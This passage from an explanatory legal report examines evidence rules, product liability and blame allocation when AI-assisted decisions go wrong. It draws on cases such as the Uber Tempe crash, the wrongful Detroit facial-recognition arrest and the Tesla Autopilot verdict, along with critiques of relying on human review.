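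In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI. The party offering the output would have to notify the other side beforehand and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

The draft's explanatory note lists what judges would usually consider:

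- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it;
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why the system works.

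If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The Cures Act exemption, by contrast, depends on open reasoning and not on the error rate.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May the committee decided not to move it forward and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching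 toward mothballing" the whole AI evidence project.

The disagreement is partly about whether there is a problem to solve. According to Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thinks that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addresses speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

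The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that there is a gap but would fill it differently. In the abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same, the rule against *hearsay* would generally exclude it, because witnesses usually can't repeat what someone else told them. Bellin would extend that rule, with its exceptions, to statements by AI. The committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

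For now, a party may be able to avoid the reliability test by introducing AI output through an ordinary witness. The draft rule would prevent this in the simplest cases. A technician who types in a question and prints the answer would not count as an expert, so the output would still need proof of reliability. An expert who relied on the output would have to satisfy Rule 702.

But a witness could adopt the machine's conclusion. Suppose an officer runs a face search, looks at the top match and tells the jury, "That is the man in the video." The prosecution could argue that it is offering the officer's own identification, not a product of AI. The draft does not specify how much a person must add before the rule no longer applies. The identification might deserve to be accepted on its own if the officer already knew the defendant, but if the officer had never seen him before the search, the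 jury would be relying heavily on software that nobody had shown to be reliable.

The same difficulty need not arise when AI only suggests where to look. If a fraud score leads an investigator to bank statements that prove an undeclared salary, the court can judge the statements without knowing how accurate the score is.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU has done more to help injured people get evidence. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove, with help from the directive, that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

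Suppose the patient with the missed tumour sues the maker of the scan program:

1. She first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a second radiologist's opinion that the tumour was easy to see.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for tumours of that kind. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
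3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It also does so if she shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
4. If she proves a defect and her harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her harm, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

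The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and its own test data might help. If a good program would have missed three of the five tumours that this one missed, the maker could argue that the patient's tumour would probably have gone unnoticed anyway.

Under the directive, the maker owes the injured person just as much even if someone else contributed to the harm, such as a radiologist who also missed the tumour. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from that other person.

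The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use professionally. A benefits claimant could not use it if they only lost money, nor could a job applicant whom a program unfairly rejected. Companies can't claim under it either, so a deployer can't use these disclosure rules to get test data from its supplier.

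The timing also limits one of the presumptions. If a provider breaches the AI Act's testing duties for high-risk systems, an injured person might use the breach to establish a defect, but none of those duties applies before December 2027.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It applied to claims based on fault, which could have included claims about discrimination. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If an injured person proved fault and met certain other conditions, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output.

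The draft did not cover harm caused by a person who had considered an AI system's advice and then acted. A patient whose scan was wrongly filed as healthy could have used the new rules if a program had filed it automatically, but not if a radiologist had filed it after getting the program's advice.

The Commission reasoned that harm in the second case can be traced to a human act, so its cause is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. This is persuasive if the radiologist ignored the scan or was plainly careless, but less so if the radiologist reasonably trusted a program with a good reputation. The radiologist might then not be at fault, and the evidence that the program was unreliable would be in the provider's files. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The study attributed 45.5% of their errors with AI assistance to automation bias.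 Tracing the harm from such an error to a human act explains only part of what went wrong.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exclusion gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. A hospital or supplier could have avoided the disclosure rules by adding a reviewer, even one who caught few errors. Citizens' groups had other objections, including that the draft protected commercial secrets at the expense of injured people.

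The exclusion never took effect. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend mainly on national law and on the access to evidence that national courts allow.

### What a deployer can prove without the provider's data

A deployer may also lack the evidence it needs, even when the law expects it to justify a decision. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that an organisation tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Without version records, it may be impossible to tell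 which configuration produced a disputed result.

If the supplier refuses to give the fictional benefits office the fraud score's test data, the office can still test the score's accuracy itself. It could take a random sample of flagged claims, have experienced investigators establish the facts without seeing the scores, and count how many of the claimants were honest. If 12 of 300 flags were wrong, the office would estimate that 4% of the flags on its own claimants are wrong. To find out how much fraud the score misses, the office would also need to investigate a sample of claims that the score cleared.

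For some purposes, this would be better evidence than the supplier's. The supplier may have tested the program on another region's claims, or adjusted it until it did well on the test. A company can have good reasons to keep test data private, since the files may contain personal information and other developers could train their programs to pass the test. But outsiders can test software without relying on the maker's word, as the National Physical Laboratory did in its study of police facial recognition.

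The office could establish only so much alone. A sample of 300 would reveal little about a small group of claimants or an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The office might know that the score is wrong for 4% of flagged claims but be unable to explain why one woman's claim scored 92. If the supplier changed the program after the test, the 4% figure might no longer apply.

The office could deal with some of this in its contract by requiring a version number with every score, notice before each update, error rates for different groups and permission for an independent expert to test the program. A small council may not have the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but a national government buying for many offices probably does. The government could also refuse to buy without them, which would put the burden of proof back on the supplier before any claimant was harmed.

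## Who is held responsible when a reviewer misses an AI error?

The person who made the final check tends to be blamed first for a missed AI error, because that person visibly had a chance to prevent the harm. The system's manufacturer may also be held responsible. Prosecutors charged the safety driver after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2025, however, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash even though the driver admitted that he had not been watching the road. Professional rules and commercial contracts often assign the risk in advance, usually to whoever signs or uses the output.

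### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

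Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that public blame fell on them even though the designers had left out instruments the operators needed, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. An operator can therefore make a mistake and still be a moral crumple zone, if their share of the blame exceeds their share of control. Nobody can measure either share exactly, so a careless operator could use the idea as an excuse.

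### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, even to reduce the impact, and relied on the operator to act instead. The company had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic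 emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the video of what they were doing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018* (2019).

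The NTSB does not assign fault or blame when it determines "probable cause". In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

Vasquez had a brake pedal and a plain duty to watch the road, so her case is a less clear example than Three Mile Island. But the NTSB called long visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber had removed two protections against it, the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. Vasquez received a criminal punishment for her lapse and Uber received none for its decisions, so in that respect she took blame for a system that other people had made more dangerous.

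### An arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams outside his home near Detroit for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A Detroit detective put that photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor. The contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, picked out Williams.

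The police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy investigative work. The companies behind the software also pointed to the human steps. *The New York Times* reported in June 2020 that NEC, which made one of the algorithms, said a match alone did not positively identify a person, and that the head of Rank One, which made another, questioned the contractor's value as an eyewitness. The search report carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

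They had a point, since the detective had ignored the warning and had no solid independent evidence. But the line-up was a poor check on the software, and more diligence would have done little to fix that. A face search picks out people who resemble the person in the video, so a witness who knows only the video is likely to choose the same wrong man.

The department's leaders also knew that the software was unreliable on its own. Craig told a public meeting that it would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied only on it. A manager at DataWorks Plus, which supplied the system, told *The New York Times* that the company did not formally measure the system's accuracy or bias. Nobody had shown that the investigators' checks could make up for errors on that scale.

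Williams sued the city, Craig and the detective, but not the software companies, which paid nothing. In 2024 the city, as the software's deployer, paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules. The remedy therefore changed police procedure instead of only disciplining a detective. Officers may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone, or go straight from a search to a photo line-up without other evidence.

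### Two-thirds the driver, one-third Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

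In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Although Tesla bore the smaller share of the fault, it had to pay more than $42 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

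Tesla (2025) argued after the verdict that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's speed limit, and Tesla said no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. The plaintiffs' expert had conceded that McGee could have crashed the same way without Autopilot.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what it knew and allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the owner's manual said the steering feature was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on along two-lane country roads like this one. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for McGee's inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.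 Tesla had these records but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The car also detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not sound an alert about them.

The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. This reply is a serious objection to the braking feature but a weaker one to the road restriction, since Tesla had itself told drivers where not to use the system.

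In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $127 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry dates from July, lists the appeal as pending.

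Who the victims were may have mattered. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which involved a driver who had been drinking, the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, and a company can more easily argue that a driver was in charge than that a bystander was.

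### Could the driver have been an effective overseer?

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer offer a more exact way to ask how much control a person had. Faas and colleagues give their names as *causal power* (the means to intervene), *epistemic access* (knowledge of the risk), *self-control* and *fitting intentions* (motivation). The court's account of the Key Largo crash allows a rough assessment of McGee:

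- **Causal power.** He had it. He could brake and steer at any time, and both sides agreed that the crash could have been avoided or made less severe if he had done his part as a driver.
- **Epistemic access.** He mostly had it. The road ahead was visible for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed, and he knew that spotting stop signs was his job. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, a belief that Tesla's publicity may have encouraged.
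- **Self-control.** Nothing in the order suggests that he was drunk or exhausted. He chose to reach for the phone, though months of driving with Autopilot may have made that feel safer than it was.
- **Fitting intentions.** His record is poor. Someone who repeatedly restarts Autopilot after being locked out for inattention isn't trying very hard to supervise it.

The result explains why a jury might put most of the fault on McGee and still hold Tesla liable. He could have met all four conditions but did not. Tesla had months of evidence that he was failing at least one, and it could have responded.

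The conditions were written to identify effective oversight, so an unmet condition does not determine who is to blame. A drunk driver lacks self-control and is therefore an ineffective overseer, but the drinking makes the driver more blameworthy. An exhausted nurse on a third consecutive night shift also lacks self-control, but the hospital that scheduled the shifts may deserve more of the blame. Assigning fault therefore requires asking who caused each condition to go unmet.

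### Fault that follows control

In a 2026 proposal on fault-based civil claims, the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that signing a decision isn't enough to make someone liable. She says a court should ask whether the operator had a material capacity to control the process and whether they used it. She uses Spain and France as examples. Her abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026).

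Her conditions for that capacity are access to relevant information, functional understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. The first two roughly correspond to epistemic access and the last two to causal power. Motivation and self-control are not on her list and seem to belong to her second question, whether the operator used that capacity. This separation suits a law of fault better, because an inattentive operator who had good information and a working override can't escape liability by pointing to the inattention.

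Suppose a caseworker in the fictional benefits office has four minutes per file, no explanation of the fraud score, and a manager who must approve every departure from it. She formally makes the decision, but under Silva Urdaneta's test she lacks most of the capacity to control it, so her signature on a wrongful refusal would be little evidence that she was at fault. If she instead has an hour, the full file and the freedom to depart from the score without approval, but approves the refusal without reading the file, she has that capacity and fails to use it.

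Two further steps keep the proposal from moving all blame upwards. First, poor oversight creates liability only if it caused the harm. Second, if the caseworker lacked control, the office or the supplier doesn't become liable automatically, and the court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. The office set the four-minute limit, while the supplier may have decided not to explain the score.

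On causation, Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of *loss of chance*, which lets a court compensate someone for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. The patient with the missed tumour loses her case under the ordinary rule because a better program would have had only a 40% chance of finding it. Under loss of chance, she might recover about 40% of her loss. A claimant whom a rushed caseworker failed could make the same argument, but would need figures for how often rushed and well-supported caseworkers catch errors, which offices rarely measure.

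The proposal also has a practical weakness, because an employer can document training, access and a formal right to disagree much more easily than a caseworker can prove that using that right would have harmed her career. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability (records of what happened) as evidence about control, not as a form of control. Useful records would have to include how long reviewers spent on each file and what happened when they disagreed.

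### Doctors and lawyers who sign

Professional rules usually hold the person who signs a document responsible for its contents. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2025 the High Court in England warned that lawyers who cite fictitious cases risk referral to their regulator or proceedings for contempt of court. It said that leaders of firms and chambers must also take practical steps to prevent such citations.

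This seems fair for citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and learn conclusively whether it exists. The American Bar Association's guidance of July 2024 lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program's contract summaries against a sample of the contracts, and found them accurate, doesn't necessarily have to read every contract.

Doctors rarely have such a quick test. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sees a problem with requiring doctors to verify AI findings by eye. If a hospital buys a program because it detects patterns in scans that people can't see, even a careful doctor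 can't meet that requirement.

Jurors may judge doctors more harshly for missing a diagnosis if an AI had caught it. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient. When the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had rejected the finding, 73% did. For lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Compared with using no AI, agreeing with a mistaken AI did not reduce the share siding with the patient by a statistically clear amount.

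These people read short summaries and did not deliberate as a real jury would. Still, the result suggests a radiologist has a legal reason to follow the AI's alarms even when they look wrong. That could lead to more follow-up scans and biopsies for healthy patients, a harmful override that never appears in a lawsuit about a missed cancer. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient if they also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. A measured error rate can therefore protect the reviewer as well as the patient, because it helps a jury understand why the reviewer might reasonably have disagreed with the AI.

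### How contracts and insurance move the risk

Contracts often prevent a deployer that pays for a reviewer's mistake from recovering the money from the AI provider. In its December 2024 terms of use, for example, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it, and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Business contracts are negotiable, but a cap tied to a year's fees is common.

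If the fictional benefits office pays £100,000 a year for its fraud score, and wrong flags cost it £2 million in compensation and legal fees, such a cap leaves it with at least £1.9 million of the loss. A clause that requires human review makes its position worse, because the supplier can say the office broke the contract if a caseworker approved a wrong flag without checking it. The EU's new product liability rules stop a provider from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but they don't help the deployer.

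The promise to pay that Bauer wants from providers would instead move the risk to them. The sum would have to exceed the loss, because failures are hard to prove. If a failure costs the client £1 million and the client can prove it only half the time, the provider would have to promise £2 million to cover the loss on average. Courts in some countries won't enforce a promise to pay much more than the actual loss, and the client can't collect more than the provider and its insurer can pay.

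Insurers have been reducing what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. A supplier without cover must pay claims itself, which gives it a reason to insist on a low cap on its liability. If the deployer's policy has the same exclusion, the deployer bears the loss, or the person harmed does if the deployer can't pay. An exclusion written for generative AI wouldn't apply to a conventional fraud score, though other policies may have broader wording.

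Htin argues that insurers can make AI safer by charging more for riskier systems and by collecting data on accidents. An exclusion removes that price signal. It may also lead a careful deployer to demand test results before buying, but a small council that has already signed a five-year contract can do little in response.

### When should the reviewer or deployer pay?

It makes sense for the people who use AI to bear some liability. They decide when to rely on it, and they can often learn facts about a case that the provider can't. If they were never liable for mistakes, they would have less reason to look for those facts. The provider also can't prevent every misuse of a general tool, and if it were liable for all misuse, it might withdraw useful products or features.

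American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a phone call costs the benefits office £4 and prevents a wrongful refusal on 1 in every 100 flagged claims, and each refusal costs a claimant £1,000. The call saves claimants £10 on average, so skipping it is negligent. If it prevents only 1 wrongful refusal in 1,000, it saves £1 and the office can reasonably skip it. If the office has never measured the score's errors, it doesn't know whether the call is worth making.

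The argument weakens when the reviewer has little choice. Managers at naviHealth reportedly held staff to within 1% of a program's prediction, so the staff had little say in whether to rely on it. Htin describes a similar bind for social workers, who face blame for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, and for enforcing bias if they follow a score that discriminates. Chiodo and colleagues call it "scapegoating" when the law holds people responsible for failures outside their control, such as a badly designed review process.

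Liability also can't make people stay attentive for longer than they are able to. McGee looked away from the road even though his own life depended on watching it, which is a stronger incentive than any lawsuit. When lapses are predictable, the party that can design around them is better placed to prevent the harm. Lawyers and economists call this party the *cheapest cost avoider*. For example, a supplier might be able to correct a fault in its fraud score once for £200,000, while 500 offices each spending £2,000 on extra checks would spend £1 million in total.

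The case for liability is usually stronger against the deployer than against the individual reviewer. The benefits office chose the score, set the time per file and could have planted errors to measure how many its caseworkers catch. The caseworker controlled none of that and probably couldn't pay a large award. If the office could shift liability to her, it would keep the savings from faster reviews without paying for the harm they cause.

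Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another person was at fault, including the reviewer who missed the error.

Holding the office that deployed the AI liable makes less sense if the supplier withheld test results the office had asked for, because the office then lacked the information to set a safe workload. The same is true if the supplier changed the model without notice after the office had tested it, because the office had no way to know that its own figures were out of date.

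## Should human review be allowed to excuse missing evidence?

Human review is a poor excuse for missing evidence about an AI system, because nobody can know whether the review works without evidence about the reviewer. Critics of human review and advocates of automation largely agree on this, but they disagree about what should happen once the evidence exists. Some think a person should decide certain cases even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

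### The case against relying on review

In 2022 Green surveyed 41 documents that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they asked of people:

- Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Most of these also let people ask for human intervention afterwards.
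- Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's system is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. In general, they wanted reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

These counts describe the documents Green found, some of which never became law, so they don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

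Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. People can't reliably provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Officials also assume that oversight works, so they use it to justify algorithms they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

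His argument against this practice has four steps:

1. If officials won't let an algorithm decide without review, they must think that it makes too many mistakes or ignores something important.
2. Reviewers can't reliably correct the mistakes or supply what is missing.
3. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't remove the officials' reason for distrust.
4. The officials should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

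Green applies this to the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. He writes that if the court would not allow judges to use the score without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing them to use it with oversight.

### When reviewers catch most errors

Whether reviewers can correct an algorithm's mistakes is a factual question, and in some places they can. Green himself mentions the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many mistaken scores.

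Suppose the fictional benefits office will accept no more than 1 wrongful refusal in every 100 flagged claims. Of every 100 claims its fraud score flags, 5 are flagged wrongly, so the office can't refuse claims on the score alone. But if caseworkers clear nine of every ten wrongly flagged claimants, only 0.5 in 100 lose their benefits wrongly. The office was right to distrust the score, but it can reasonably use the score with review. Green's conclusion doesn't follow in this case, but the office knows this only because it has measured both the score and the caseworkers.

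Reviewers can catch most of a very bad system's errors and still leave too many. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. If someone didn't reply to an automated questionnaire, the system could start taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the case, 44% were wrong.

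The reviewed cases may have differed from the automated ones. If they were alike, 93 of every 100 accusations would have been wrong before review, and reviewers would have had to clear at least 94% of those to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44%. Reviewers who caught that many errors would look excellent in a test, yet nearly half of the people they accused would have been innocent. After a class action, Michigan promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

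Green also objects that better quality control makes it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use an algorithm at all, even one that expands surveillance or violates people's rights. This objection would apply even if reviewers were perfect. It concerns certain uses of algorithms, so it would apply equally to a flawless face-recognition program that nobody reviewed.

### Evidence first, then public approval

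Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would publish a report on the algorithm and any planned human review, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

In the report, the agency would first have to justify using the algorithm in the decision. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with stronger proof required when the stakes are higher. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it performs the task accurately and fairly, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development.

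An algorithm can do most or all of the deciding if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Only people should decide if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may help only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would also have to test them together. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with ordinary people, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it, and would keep monitoring both afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before an algorithm was used.

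As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent. National agencies could instead publish a proposal and respond to comments, as US agencies do when they write regulations.

Under this approach, human review counts as ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. The benefits office would therefore have to produce figures for its score and its caseworkers before using the score on real claims.

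The proposal has drawbacks. A small council may not be able to afford the experiments, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. Voters might also approve a harmful tool if it mostly burdens an unpopular minority. Green also asks for proof from an agency that wants to use an algorithm, but not from one whose staff decide without one. If caseworkers alone get 15% of claims wrong, keeping the old procedure while the agency runs experiments also harms people.

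*Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (2024) shares Green's view that human review isn't enough, but still treats it as an essential supplement to other safeguards. It proposes banning some high-risk machine judgments and regulating others according to their risk.

### What is the reviewer for?

Nobody can test whether human review works without first knowing what it is supposed to achieve. Crootof and two other law professors think lawmakers often skip this step and fall into what they call the *MABA-MABA trap*, though the three disagree about the merits of human and machine decisions.

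The name "MABA-MABA" comes from lists of what "Men Are Better At" and what "Machines Are Better At", which go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. Machines are better at repetitive work, for example, and people are better at improvising. A policymaker who worries that an algorithm is inflexible may add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But each changes how the other works, and together they can be as slow as the person and as inflexible as the algorithm.

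Human control can make a system less safe, as it did on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors accidentally transfer the steering between stations. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

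Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they expect a person to play. The paper lists nine roles, and a more accurate system could replace the person in only some of them.

| Role | What the person does | Could better accuracy make the person unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, counters bias and allows for individual circumstances | Often |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | Partly, if it also breaks down less often |
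| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person with respect | No |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | No |
| Stand-in | Serves as a sign that someone has addressed the risk | No, though the sign may be empty |
| Friction | Slows the process down | No, though a built-in delay might |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Helps others use the system | No, though better design might |

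Error rates are the right test of human review as a way to correct mistakes. Suppose a program estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. If the program had that information and used it properly, the correction would be unnecessary. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the aim of reducing errors is a reason to stop using them.

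The roles also require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them but need not be able to change them. A reviewer who absorbs blame only has to be present. The benefits office says that a caseworker makes every decision, but it doesn't specify which of these roles the caseworker has.

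Some people also have an interest in keeping the answer vague. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals may defend their jobs by saying they catch errors. That argument can hide the option of requiring a better system.

### Reasons, respect and a hearing

A claimant who loses her benefits usually wants to know why. Learning that the fraud score is right 99% of the time doesn't explain the decision in her case. If the state owes people reasons for serious decisions, accuracy alone doesn't meet that obligation.

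A person's explanation may not provide it either. A caseworker who doesn't understand the score can only make up a justification afterwards. People do seem to care who decides, though. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But their judgments depended far more on whether the data was gathered specifically for that decision or compiled by a third party.

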